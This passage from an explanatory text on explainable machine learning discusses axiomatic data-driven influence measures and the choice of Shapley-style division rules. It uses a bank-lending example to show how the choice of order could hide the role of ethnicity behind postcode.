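Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, avoid impossible combinations by using only a set of real cases and the decisions made about them, without running the model. Their central axiom is a different kind of monotonicity. If someone argues that a bank rejected an applicant for being old, finding an older applicant whom the bank also rejected should strengthen the argument, and finding one whom it accepted should weaken it. Another axiom, non-bias, requires that every feature have zero influence on average if every decision except the one being explained were made by coin toss. Cost sharing has no equivalent axiom because mistaking noise for a pattern is not a concern there.

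Together with four more technical axioms, these lead to the formula

φ(x) = Σ (y − x) × α(‖y − x‖) × s(x, y)

where the sum runs over the other cases y, and s is 1 if x and y got the same decision and −1 if they did not. The function α gives each case a weight that depends only on its distance from x. Suppose the bank rejected a 50-year-old and a 60-year-old, but accepted a 40-year-old and a 55-year-old. If every weight is 1, the influence of age on the first rejection is 10 + 10 − 5 = 15. It is positive, so being older counts towards rejection.

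The axioms don't determine α, so they identify a family of measures rather than a single one. Sliwinski and colleagues write that no set of axioms is universally correct. One of their axioms, which requires that rotating the data rotates the influences in the same way, looks doubtful for explanations. It makes sense for positions on a map, but rotating age and income would mix years with euros. For most choices of α, recording income in thousands of euros would also change the influence of age. Although the axioms were written for explanation, the measures describe a pattern in the decisions, not how the model made them. The method never queries the model, so it can't show whether the bank uses age at all. If older applicants tend to have lower incomes and the bank looks only at income, age still gets a score.

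### Fitting the division to the question

Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend choosing a quantity worth explaining, then a value function, and then a complete division that suits the study's purpose, rather than looking for a better fixed list of axioms. They take the divisions from two large families. The Harsanyi set contains the rules that split joint effects in fixed proportions, like the three splits of "very good". The Weber set contains the rules that assign a probability to each order of joining and use those probabilities to average the players' marginal contributions. The Shapley value belongs to both families, and Frye and colleagues' asymmetric values belong to the Weber set.

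In the beetle example, a rule that always puts temperature last gives temperature all the credit, because the mutations produce nothing until the temperature is right. Choosing an order can therefore serve the same purpose as choosing a foil, but this gives up symmetry. It addresses the objection about selecting causes more directly than the new axioms do, since the person asking can decide which contrast matters.

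The freedom is also a problem when the person choosing the rule has something to hide. In the earlier example of the bank whose model uses postcodes, the conditional game gave 3 points to postcode and 2 to ethnicity. If the bank may choose the order, it can put postcode first and report 5 points for postcode and none for ethnicity. If an auditor chooses, ethnicity can come first and get 4 of the 5 points. Each list is complete, and each is an answer to a reasonable question. Requiring equal weights in advance would at least stop the bank from picking the order that suits it, though the bank could still pick the value function. This practical argument for symmetry, like the economists' best arguments, depends on the people involved having interests of their own.
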